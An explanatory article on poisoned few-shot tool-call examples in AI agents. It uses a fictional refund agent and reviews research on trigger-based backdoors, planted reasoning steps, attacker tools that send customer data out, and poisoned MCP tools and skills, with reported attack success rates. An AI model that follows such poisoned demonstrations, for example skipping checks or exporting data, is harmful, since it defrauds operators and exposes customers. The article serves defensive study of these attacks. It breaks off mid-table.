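# Poisoned few-shot examples of tool calls in AI agents

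## What is a few-shot tool-calling example, and how can it be poisoned?

A few-shot tool-calling example is a short worked example in a language model's input that shows how to use an external program. It pairs a request with the calls that answer it, and the model imitates the pattern when it receives a similar request. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has planted or altered to make the model misuse the program. For example, the model may pick the wrong operation, fill in a wrong value or skip a check. An example that is merely out of date can do the same damage, so the problem is also partly one of software maintenance.

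### Agents, tools and demonstrations

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A tool is a function in another program, or an API (an interface that lets programs use one another). Typical examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* are fetching the weather, reading a customer's account details and refunding a lost order.

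The model reads a tool definition, which consists of a name, a plain-language description and an argument schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments, with the type of each and whether it is required. When a tool seems useful, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and values for its arguments. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that the developer's application, rather than the model, then runs the function, although the AI company's servers run some built-in tools. The result goes back to the model, which either answers the user or writes another call. An agent chain is a sequence of such calls, or of several agents, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones.

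A model's information about its tools comes from its training and its context, the input it processes before it produces output. The context can include tool definitions and few-shot examples, which researchers usually call demonstrations. Each example pairs a request with the tool calls for it. In-context learning means using such examples to shape the model's output without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes a model picking up a pattern from a handful of input and output pairs, and contrasts this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training.

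### Why developers add examples

A tool's schema defines which calls are valid, but not which are customary. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates this with `create_ticket`, a tool that files support tickets. Only the title is required. The due date is a string, so "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both valid. The reporter's ID is also a string, and the schema doesn't specify whether it should be a bare number or have a prefix. It also doesn't specify when a ticket needs the reporter's contact details, or how the escalation level should depend on the priority. A model may guess when the schema leaves out such details. Anthropic warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude might fill in New York.

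Anthropic's remedy is an extra field in the tool definition, `input_examples`, which holds sample arguments. The `create_ticket` tool has three samples: a login failure in production with critical priority, full contact details and an escalation; a feature request with labels and a reporter but no contact details; and a documentation task with only a title. A model can work out from these how to format dates and IDs, and that it should escalate only serious faults. Such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests. The company doesn't name the model or the tasks behind those figures, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

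An older experiment, described in more detail, supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) let a model try out 50 APIs, kept the valid attempts as pairs of an instruction and a call, and then gave GPT-4 the eight pairs closest to each new request. Correct calls rose from 60.8% to 76.3%. GPT-4's calls were already well-formed 96.1% of the time without the examples and 97.7% with them, so the examples mainly improved its choice of API and values. Newer systems also get values wrong. In *Agent Seer* (2026), a study of scenarios generated from tool specifications, wrong values were the main fault in 223 records and wrong argument names in 11.

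Examples don't always help. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 with good documentation and no demonstrations did about as well on two benchmarks as it did with 12 or 16 demonstrations. OpenAI recommends examples for recurring failures but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks clear descriptions first and suggests examples for complex inputs. The case for examples is therefore strongest where the schema and the description don't specify a convention, which is also where nothing else in the context contradicts a bad example.

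### A refund agent and its demonstration

Consider a fictional online shop whose agent handles refund requests with four tools:

- `find_order` takes a customer's email address and an item, and returns the order number, the price and the delivery date.
- `check_refund` takes the order number and a reason ("damaged", "not received" or "changed mind"), applies the shop's policy, and returns whether a refund is due and how much.
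- `issue_refund` takes the order number and an amount, and pays.
- `queue_for_review` takes the order number and a note, and hands the case to a member of staff.

The policy gives customers 90 days to report damaged goods, which they may keep. Customers who change their minds have 30 days and must send the item back. Staff look at every report of a missing parcel.

A clean demonstration starts from a request: a customer writes that the kettle in a recent order arrived cracked. The calls follow.

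1. `find_order(email: "ana@example.com", item: "kettle")` returns order A-1042, 34.00 euros, delivered six days ago.
2. `check_refund(order_id: "A-1042", reason: "damaged")` returns "refund due, 34.00".
3. `issue_refund(order_id: "A-1042", amount: 34.00)` returns "paid".

The agent then tells the customer that the money is on its way. An agent that imitates this run takes the reason from the customer's own words, takes the amount from `check_refund`, and waits for the result of that check before paying. None of these habits appears in the four schemas.

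A bad demonstration can break those habits in five ways.

| What changes | In the bad demonstration | What an agent does if it copies the change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool chosen | A customer reports a missing parcel, and `issue_refund` stands where `queue_for_review` belongs | Pays claims that staff should have looked at |
| The arguments | A customer has changed their mind, and `check_refund` receives the reason "damaged" | Applies the generous rule for damaged goods to other returns |
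| The order of steps | `issue_refund` comes before `check_refund` | Pays first and finds out afterwards whether a refund was due |
| A check left out | `find_order` leads straight to `issue_refund` | Pays without consulting the policy at all |
| The response to an error | `check_refund` times out, and `issue_refund` follows anyway | Treats a failed check as a passed one |

The last row covers the agent's fallback, which is what it does when a tool call fails. It may retry, use another tool, stop or ask a person.

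Every call in the table fits its schema. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, distinguishes syntactic errors, which violate the schema, from semantic errors, which conform to it but are still inappropriate. The bad demonstrations in the table are all semantic errors, so automatic schema validation does not catch them. Anthropic rejects any entry in `input_examples` that breaks the tool's schema, but its documentation describes no other check. The field holds sample arguments for a single tool, so it can contain a wrong value but cannot by itself show a wrong sequence of calls or a bad reaction to an error. Showing those requires an example with at least several steps.

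Agents make the same mistakes without an attacker. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026), which presents a method for generating hard training tasks, uses a model to sort faulty calls into types that include the wrong tool, missing calls, incorrect parameters and wrong order. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes another failure, in which an agent combines individually plausible calls into an unsafe workflow. This overlap helps an attacker because a wrong refund caused by a poisoned example looks like an accidental one.

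Some evidence suggests that an agent may copy a call because it appears in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models that had made a call, seen it fail, and had to choose again. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, even though the transcript now contained the error message. Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text alone explained 83% of the effect. These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial agents use, and the copied text was a failed attempt, not a demonstration. The result makes copying plausible but does not measure how often current agents copy poisoned examples.

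### One wrong argument, followed through the chain

Suppose the refund agent has learned to give "damaged" as the reason for returns in general, as in the second row of the table. A customer asks to return a lamp after 45 days because it does not suit the room. The shop's deadline for returning it passed two weeks ago.

The agent calls `find_order` and gets the right order. It then calls `check_refund` with the right order number and the reason "damaged". The tool has no access to the customer's message, so it correctly applies the 90-day rule to the reason it received and returns "refund due, 59.00". The agent passes 59.00 to `issue_refund`, which pays the customer, who also keeps the lamp. The shop's records now show a damaged lamp, a passed check and a payment that matches the approved amount. The only sign of a problem is the customer's original message, two steps back, and no later step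 compares it with the stated reason unless the agent does so unprompted.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how often one such value leads to a wrong final answer. The experiment ran each task twice with the same model. In one run, software intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. Where the altered call executed without an error message, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In more than half of the tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

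Those models are now old, and many failed often even without interference. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They cut off logs of real e-commerce workflows at a chosen point and let the agent continue. At that point the agent found either the correct value, an obvious failure, or a plausible but wrong value. Agents completed 72% to 83% of tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with an obvious failure, and 28% to 40% with the plausible wrong value. They noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs.

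The type of error mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues swapped a category for a neighbouring one, agents noticed in about 12% of runs, and their success rate fell to less than a third of normal. Replacing "changed mind" with "damaged" is this kind of swap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category, unlike a wrong number, looks odd only to someone who considers the context.

No agent in either experiment copied the bad value from an example, so the results probably overstate how well the refund agent would notice and recover from its error. Gurram's agents had asked about London and received an answer about Manchester, so they could in principle spot the mismatch. When an agent writes the wrong argument itself, the answer matches its question. In the RITE benchmark, repeating the call to the original tool returned the correct value. Agents that noticed a problem and repeated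 the call succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 39% for those that noticed a problem but didn't repeat it. A second call to `check_refund` with "damaged" would return the same wrong approval.

### How demonstrations reach the context

Developers supply some demonstrations themselves. OpenAI advises them to put examples in the developer message, which carries the application's rules and takes priority over the user's messages in OpenAI's models. It also advises them to keep prompts in the application's code, where colleagues can review changes. The developer can alter these demonstrations, and so can anyone else with write access to the code or its settings. The author of a template or public collection that the developer copied an example from can also alter it, though less visibly.

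Other examples come with a tool or a skill. Many agents find outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server list its tools for any agent that connects. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the server supplies each tool's name, description and schema, and that the model reads the description as trusted context. Whoever runs the server can put an example in the description and can replace it after users have approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. Mistakes get in this way too, since *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) finds no well-established quality standards for MCP descriptions. A skill, which is an installable package of instructions, examples and scripts for one kind of task, gives its author a similar opportunity.

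The remaining route is agent memory, a store of past runs, facts and rules from which software retrieves entries for later tasks. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes agents that collect their own runs and draw different examples from the collection for each decision. This approach is appealing because it can improve performance substantially. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), recorded runs chosen to suit the task beat a single fixed run by 20.8 points on reliability over repeated attempts, and by 23.2 points on robustness to variations of a task. Because the agent records its own runs, nobody needs to write the demonstrations. Anyone who can edit the store can change them, but so can someone without access to it, such as a customer of the refund agent, if their request or document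 shapes a run that the agent later saves and reuses.

### Honest mistakes, injected commands and poisoned training data

Suppose the shop once had a single rule for all returns, and the developer typed "damaged" into every example because the reason made no difference. The shop later introduced separate rules, but nobody updated the examples. The agent now sees the same demonstration that an attacker might have planted, and it handles the lamp in the same way. Zhang and colleagues list outdated values as a type of silent error but leave them out of the benchmark, because an agent cannot recognise a value as outdated without dated evidence that it normally does not see. An agent has the same difficulty recognising an outdated example.

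Intent still matters because an attacker can choose the mistake that benefits them most and tie it to a trigger, a word or condition that must be present before the bad behaviour appears, so that routine tests pass. An accidental error tends to surface whenever the relevant case comes up. Wrong arguments can also come from sources other than demonstrations. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) traces such failures to tool documents, user queries and tool results, so a single wrong refund is weak evidence that any particular example is at fault.

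A poisoned demonstration also differs from an injected command. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent processes, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys it. *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, discusses malicious tool descriptions and treats "hidden instructions", which order the agent to do something, and "misleading examples" as separate types of attack. Its misleading example is a sample call to a data-fetching tool in which the address belongs to the attacker. The sample contains no order and looks like the kind of help that developers want a tool description to include.

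Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so a habit learned from it remains even when the prompt is clean. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards, on data that contained cues related to web search. When the cue appeared in mathematics problems that called for code, the agents ran needless searches at rates up to 39.2% higher. Wang and colleagues used one pool of tool-use examples both for fine-tuning and as demonstrations, which shows that the same example can serve either purpose. An example in the context, however, affects the model only while it is there. If the developer deletes it, the next task starts clean, unless the agent has saved a run that copied the mistake and retrieves that run as an example.

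## What happens when examples written into the prompt are poisoned?

A poisoned demonstration does damage only if the model copies the harmful part of it. For years, researchers have studied what models copy from demonstrations, mostly on tasks far simpler than tool use. Their results help explain why poisoning works almost every time in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

### What a model takes from its examples

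Models can benefit from examples even when the answers in them are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3. They gave the models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set. Performance fell by at most 5 points. It usually fell further, by 3 to 16 points, when they replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the models had to generate the answer directly. The models apparently used the examples to learn the layout, the kind of input to expect and the range of possible answers. Four examples already gave a clear gain, and using more than eight added little.

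Consistently wrong examples do more harm than randomly labelled ones, because they give the model a pattern to copy. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested such examples in *Overthinking the Truth*, for instance by labelling every positive text "negative". With 40 of them, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points lower than with 40 correct examples. With random labels, it was 15 points lower. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J also became about twice as likely to choose the particular wrong label that the examples taught, so it was copying the error, not just making more mistakes at random.

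Halawi and colleagues then looked for where in the model the copying happens. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer after each one. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples up to about layer 13, then diverged sharply. Much of the divergence came from attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier text. Some heads in the late layers picked up the labels of similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap on average and caused almost no loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models given sums whose answers were all one too high, and identified two further groups of heads that help to process incorrect examples. A model may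 therefore be heading for the right answer partway through its layers but still copy the wrong one from its examples.

The order of the examples matters too. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) cites work in which rearranging the same examples moved performance from near-random to the best then known. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) describes this sensitivity as common to various models, and mentions a method that puts the example most similar to the request last. A poisoned example might therefore have a strong effect in some orderings and none in others.

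Most of this research used models that are now several generations old. More recent models seem to need worked examples less, at least in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, among others, on school and competition problems. After they corrected a scoring script that had misread answers in an unexpected format, the stronger models generally did at least as well without examples as with them. Replacing half the text in the examples with "XXX" did little harm to the largest Qwen model's performance. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, still benefited from the worked solutions.

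Even so, a strong model probably would not ignore poisoned tool calls in general. A capable model can already do arithmetic, so examples add little there, but it needs to be given a local convention, such as a particular shop's practice of sending every missing parcel to staff. Anthropic measured a gain in accuracy from sample arguments, which suggests that recent models do use the content of examples when a task depends on such a convention. Cheng and colleagues also found that examples still shape the format of the output, which in an agent arguably includes the usual sequence of calls.

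### From sentiment labels to reasoning steps

A backdoor is an attack that takes effect only when a trigger appears. *ICLShield* (2025) gives a formal definition for examples in the prompt. The prompt starts with n clean pairs of an input x and an output y. The attacker adds m pairs in which the input x̂ contains a trigger and the output is the attacker's target, yₜ:

Sₜ = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)} ∪ {(x̂₁, yₜ), …, (x̂ₘ, yₜ)}

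The attack works if the model gives the normal output for an input without the trigger and yₜ for an input with it.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that poisoned examples can work even when all their labels are correct. Their attack, ICLAttack, inserts an irrelevant sentence into some of the correctly labelled negative film reviews among the examples. The model associates the sentence with the negative label, and then classifies a positive review as negative if the sentence appears in it. On OPT, a family of open models, the attack succeeded in 95.0% of cases on average across three text-classification datasets, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The success rate stayed above 90% when the prompt contained more than four poisoned examples. For one OPT model, however, it fell from nearly 100% to 36% when the sentence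 was at the beginning of the texts instead of the end.

For tool use, the correct labels are worrying because they could hide the attack from a reviewer. Suppose that every demonstration in which a customer mentions the shop's loyalty scheme correctly ends with a refund. A reviewer who checks the examples one at a time will approve all of them, but the agent might still learn to issue a refund when a customer mentions the scheme. This is an extrapolation, since Zhao and colleagues tested only classification. The same skewed set of examples could also arise by accident.

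The simple version of the attack mostly fails on harder tasks. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested it using examples with worked reasoning from mathematics, commonsense questions and a letter puzzle. Adding a trigger and changing only the final answer succeeded in at most 18.3% of cases. Models apparently don't readily imitate a wrong answer that follows sound reasoning.

They then inserted one more step between the reasoning and the answer. A clean demonstration has the form [q, x₁, …, x_M, a], where q is the question, the x's are reasoning steps and a is the answer. The poisoned version is [q + trigger, x₁, …, x_M, x\*, ã]. The planted step x\* connects the trigger to a plausible operation, such as multiplying the result by 2.1, and ã is the answer that follows. The average success rate rose to 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4.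 An attack counted as successful if the model reproduced the planted step, even if the model's own calculation was wrong. In one setting on competition mathematics, for instance, GPT-4's success rate was 82.4%, but it produced the attacker's exact target answer in only 47.1% of cases.

Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger. When the examples included the planted reasoning step, GPT-4 typically described the trigger as a signal for an additional operation. Without that step, it described the phrase as playing no significant role, although it flagged some of the answers as wrong. The link in the reasoning makes the pattern learnable, and an agent's plan has plenty of room for such a link.

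Two attempted defences also lowered accuracy. Shuffling the reasoning steps within each example cut the attack's success rate on school mathematics from 97.0% to 37.7%, but doing the same to clean examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling individual words nearly eliminated the attack, but accuracy dropped to 53.5%.

### A poisoned plan of tool calls

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, carried the idea over to agents under the name "plan-of-thought backdoor". The demonstration is now a plan: a task q, planning steps p₁ to pᵣ and an action a. The attacker changes it to [q + trigger, p₁, …, pᵣ, p\*, ã], where p\* is a planted planning step and ã is the action that the attacker wants. The attack has three parts:

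1. The attacker alters some of the plan demonstrations in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before any request.
2. The attacker adds the trigger to the user's query.
3. The attacker puts a tool of their own on the agent's tool list.

The definition then sets two goals over the range of possible queries. The agent should perform the malicious action as often as possible when the trigger is present, and the correct action as often as possible when the trigger is absent, with the altered demonstrations and the extra tool still in place.

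In the refund shop, the attacker's tool might be `archive_case`, which supposedly keeps a copy of each case but actually sends the customer's details to an outside server. In the poisoned demonstration, a customer whose kettle arrived cracked sends a request containing an odd but harmless phrase. The plan correctly calls `find_order`, `check_refund` and `issue_refund`, then calls `archive_case` and gives the phrase as the reason. Later, a real customer reports a broken vase in a message that contains the same phrase. The agent looks up the order, checks the policy, refunds the right amount and then sends the customer's details to the attacker. When a message doesn't contain the phrase, the agent stops after the refund.

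In this example, an attacker who writes to the shop as a customer can easily include the phrase, but the agent then exports only the attacker's own details. To steal other people's details, the attacker has to get the phrase into their messages, perhaps by tampering with the contact form.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested ten agents, with roles such as system administrator, financial analyst and e-commerce manager, on 13 models with 400 attack tools. They counted an attack as successful when the agent used the attacker's tool. The table shows results for seven models and the average over all 13.

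| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, poisoned prompt without trigger | Attack success after shuffling | Attack success after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 79% | 77.75% | 98.5% | 84.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 50% | 64.5% | 39.75% | 62.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.75% | 21.25% | 32% | 69% | 42% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.75% | 4% | 2.25% | 22.75% | 37.75% |
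| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 100% | 90.75% | 93.5% | 13.75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.25% | 8% | 17.25% | 16.5% | 6.25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.75% | 0% | 1% | 12.25% | 4.5% |
| Average of 13 models | 42.12% | 29.46% | 32.21% | 44.37% | 29.06% |

Individual results varied hugely around the 42% average. Some of the low figures probably reflect weak agents more than safe ones, since Mixtral completed none of its ordinary tasks. But Qwen2 72B completed only 4% of its ordinary tasks and still used the attacker's tool in 58% of the attacked ones. The attack was easier to carry out because it needed only one tool, whose name the agent could copy from the demonstration, whereas an ordinary task counted as complete only if the agent used all of the required tools.

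Without the trigger, most agents worked about as well as before, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 100% to 90.75%. Average performance rose slightly, from 29.5% to 32.2%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the poisoned demonstration also served as a useful example of a plan. The improvement would give a developer who compares versions of a prompt a reason to keep the poisoned one.

Neither defence worked well. The first shuffled the planning steps in each demonstration, as in BadChain, but the attack's average success rate rose by two points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it jumped from 17.5% to 93.5%, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues don't explain. Whatever protected that model from the original example failed when the steps were reordered. The second defence had a model reword the user's query to try to break up the trigger. This lowered the average to 29%, but GPT-4o still used the attacker's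 tool in about 85% of cases. Rewording preserves the trigger's meaning, which an agent can still respond to.

These figures may not reflect the effect of a bad example alone. In the sample demonstration that Zhang, Huang and colleagues print, the planted step explicitly states that the agent should use the tool because the trigger is in the task, and calls this very important. That is close to an instruction, so the results don't show whether agents would have inferred the same rule from the calls alone. The experiment also can't show the effect of wrong arguments, because the tools took no arguments.

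Every successful attack also involved a tool that the attacker had supplied. Causing a wrong call to `issue_refund` would be a different kind of attack, and possibly a more practical one, because the shop has already installed that tool and expects to see it in the logs. *MCPTox* (2025), a test of 20 agents, counts an attack as successful only if the poisoned agent misuses a separate, legitimate tool, but it places the poison in tool descriptions, not in worked examples.

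### Programs that wait for an object

Some agents write a short program that calls functions serving as tools, instead of issuing one call at a time. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with a suitable program. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned such demonstrations for household robots, image-processing agents and small vehicles.

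The attack works in two stages. First, each poisoned demonstration pairs an instruction containing one of several everyday words with a program that calls a function with an innocuous name. A model that copies the pattern adds the call whenever a new instruction contains one of those words. Second, the function, which the attacker has already installed on the robot, perhaps as part of an update, checks the camera for a particular object and makes the robot misbehave only if it finds one. The attack therefore requires a poisoned prompt, a trigger word in the instruction, a malicious function on the robot and the right object in view of the camera.

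ProgPrompt, one of the systems in the tests, has a language model write programs for a simulated household robot. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model and poisoned half of the demonstrations. When the instruction contained the trigger word and the trigger object was present, the robot carried out the malicious action, throwing a phone in the bin, in 82.5% of cases. The model also wrote the faulty program in 7.5% of cases where the instruction didn't contain the word. The robot's success rate on household tasks was low even without the attack, at 18%, and fell to 16% with it.

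The results were more dramatic in small tests on physical vehicles. A prototype of a commercial self-driving vehicle, told to drive slowly and stop behind a cardboard box, hit the box in eight out of ten runs when the trigger object was present and in none when it was absent.

Some of the details are relevant to tool-calling agents in general. As the share of poisoned demonstrations grew, the attack succeeded more often, but the model also wrote more faulty programs without the trigger word, which makes heavy poisoning easier to notice. Liu and colleagues also used other language models to refine the wording of the examples over several rounds. On one image task, the attack succeeded in 90.5% of cases with refined examples and 20.6% with randomly chosen, unrefined ones. Carelessly planted examples therefore seem to fail often, and the results of optimised attacks are probably a poor guide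 to how often an accidental mistake in an example would spread.

Adding eight clean examples to the prompt helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate on the same task from about 95% to 81%. Liu and colleagues also showed 20 of the faulty programs to five Python developers, who flagged none. The logic of each program looked correct, and the harmful part was inside a function whose code the developers could not see. When they could read all of the code, they found the fault in 65% of the programs, after an average of 15 minutes each. A wrong tool call can also be hard to spot if the reviewer sees the call but not what the tool does with it.

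### Would current models behave the same way?

Both agent studies date from 2024, and their success rates apply to the models of that time. The rates for today's models are hard to predict because evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more or less vulnerable.

BadChain suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable. GPT-4 had both the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate of the four models tested. Xiang and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes a model better at picking up the planted step. They also cite earlier work in which larger models were more likely to follow demonstrations that contradicted what they had learned in training.

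Zhang, Huang and colleagues find that, averaged over all the attacks in their benchmark, attack success rises and then falls as models become more capable. They explain that stronger models follow instructions better and so are easier to attack, until the strongest start to refuse. The results for poisoned plans alone don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the two best agents, but GPT-4o used the attacker's tool every time and Claude did so in fewer than a fifth of cases. Claude refused 11.75% of the tasks, so refusals can explain only a small part of the gap. Differences in how companies train their models may matter at least as much as general ability, though the benchmark was not designed to test this.

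The findings of Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong models disregard examples that teach them nothing new. If so, a poisoned example should have the least effect where the model already knows the right action well, and the most where it has nothing else to go on. A current agent would then probably not follow a demonstration that wipes a database, but it might well follow one that gives "damaged" as the standard reason for a return. This is a guess based on results in mathematics. To test it directly, one could run a current agent twice on the same tasks, once with clean demonstrations and once with a single argument altered.

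### Who is in a position to plant such an example?

Poisoning the examples in a prompt makes more sense for an attacker with limited access than for one who has taken over the whole application. Anyone who can edit an agent's system prompt could write a malicious instruction there instead, and someone with wider access could change the application's code. The attacker in Agent Security Bench can also alter the user's query and add tools. With that much control, a poisoned demonstration looks like a roundabout way to do harm.

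Xiang and colleagues and Zhang, Huang and colleagues both point to outsourced prompt writing as a risk. A business may hire a freelancer to write its system prompt, or use an outside tool to improve it. If the business reads the result before using it, it would notice an order to send customer data to an unknown address, but it might miss a wrong reason code in the fourth example. This is plausible, but neither study tested whether human reviewers overlook poisoned demonstrations. The developers who missed the faults in Liu and colleagues' experiment were reading generated programs rather than demonstrations.

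The threat is more plausible with shared templates and example libraries. Someone who contributes to a public collection or maintains a company's example file may be able to add demonstrations without being able to change the instructions, tools or code. One bad entry can also reach every agent that uses the collection. The contributor usually can't install a tool or edit other people's queries, so the attack from Agent Security Bench would not work as described. They would have to demonstrate a bad use of tools the agent already has, and rely on a condition that comes up in ordinary requests. In the refund shop, a demonstration that skips `check_refund` for some common type of order would be enough, and the contributor could then place such an order.

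Poisoned examples are a more doubtful threat in third-party agents. A company that buys a finished agent may never see its system prompt, so the supplier could easily poison it. But a dishonest supplier also controls the code and could make the agent misbehave without poisoned examples, though the examples would make the sabotage easier to deny. A more realistic attacker is someone who can edit the supplier's prompts but can't release software, either a person who works there or someone who has stolen an employee's login.

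## What happens when the examples come with a tool or a skill?

The publisher of a tool or skill usually supplies examples with it. Poisoning these examples is easier for an attacker than editing a company's prompt, because the company installs the examples itself. An agent also has good reason to copy them closely, since the people who made a tool ought to know how to call it.

### How third-party examples reach the agent

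*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that a model cannot verify the tool definitions it receives from an MCP server and generally accepts them as given. An example from the server would most likely be in the tool's description, which is free text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied 1,856 MCP tools and found that all of them had the three required fields, but optional fields were much rarer.

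Agents that write code also read documentation. In *ImportSnare* (2025), researchers altered the reference documentation for a data-processing task, and the coding assistant Copilot then recommended a solution that included a malicious package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) considers an attacker who edits only a project's setup documentation to make a coding agent install the wrong package. Projects often accept documentation changes automatically, so an attacker can make this kind of edit more easily than a change to the code.

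A skill's instructions are in a file called `SKILL.md`. At first, an agent sees only the skill's name and a short description. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the body of the file enters the context when the agent activates the skill for a request that seems relevant. The agent therefore reads any example in the body just as it starts the kind of task the example covers.

*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) studied the `SKILL.md` files of 238 skills from popular code repositories. More than 99% of the files departed from recommended writing practice in at least one way, and these faults rarely disappeared once introduced. An outdated example could plausibly persist just as long.

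According to *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents follow a loaded skill as authoritative guidance. This is mostly sensible, and human developers treat a vendor's documentation in much the same way. It becomes a problem when the vendor is dishonest or careless and the agent has no other information about how to use the tool.

### Examples and commands

Suppose the online shop installs a skill from the company that makes its returns software. A malicious version of the skill might command the agent to give "damaged" as the reason for every return. Another version might contain several worked examples of returns, all with "damaged" as the reason, including one from a customer who had changed their mind. The agent is left to infer from these examples that it should do the same. In both cases the shop pays when a customer returns a lamp because it didn't suit the room.

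An agent can recognise a suspicious command from the action requested, and developers train models to resist commands from untrusted sources. A poisoned example doesn't tell the agent to do anything, so there is no command to refuse. If the agent copies the example, it makes the resulting call as part of its own attempt to do what the user wanted.

Examples are less precise than commands, though, because an agent might copy the date format from an example and ignore the reason code. A command can also specify exactly when it applies, whereas an example is unlikely to have much effect on tasks that don't resemble it.

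Real documents often mix instructions and examples. A code sample can include a comment that gives an order, and a skill can tell the agent to run a script and then show the call that runs it. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing MCP security, describes attacks that disguise harmful code as "usage examples" in tool descriptions. To establish that an agent learns by imitation, an experiment has to show that the agent wrote its own call and carried over the harmful part of the example, not just that the code was labelled an example.

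### A test with 1,070 poisoned skills

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) put harmful content into the code examples and configuration templates of skills. They expected a coding agent to reuse an example in the code it writes for the user and to run that code as part of its normal work. Coding agents can usually write files, run commands and use the network, so copied code can do damage.

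Qu and colleagues define success as follows. Let q be the user's request, s the poisoned skill, A(q, s) the agent's run, and φ the harmful actions. The attack succeeds if

φ ⊆ exec(A(q, s)),

which means that the harmful actions are among those the agent actually executes.

Security experts wrote 81 harmful skills in 15 categories, such as stealing passwords or tampering with where a computer gets its software. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote variations, bringing the total to 1,070, and 47.5% of them tampered with software sources. In each test, Qu and colleagues loaded one skill and asked the agent to process a file with it.

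They used four agent frameworks: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. An agent framework is the software that runs a model's tool calls and manages its permissions. They ran three models in both Claude Code and OpenHands, but only the default models in Codex and Gemini CLI.

Qu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the tested models, to judge whether the agent had refused, written harmful code without running it, or run it. Two security experts checked a tenth of the cases and largely agreed with its judgments. The researchers also repeated every apparent success at least three times and counted it only if most repeats gave the same result.

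The table shows each outcome as a share of all 1,070 runs.

| Framework and model | Wrote harmful code only | Ran harmful code | Either outcome | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
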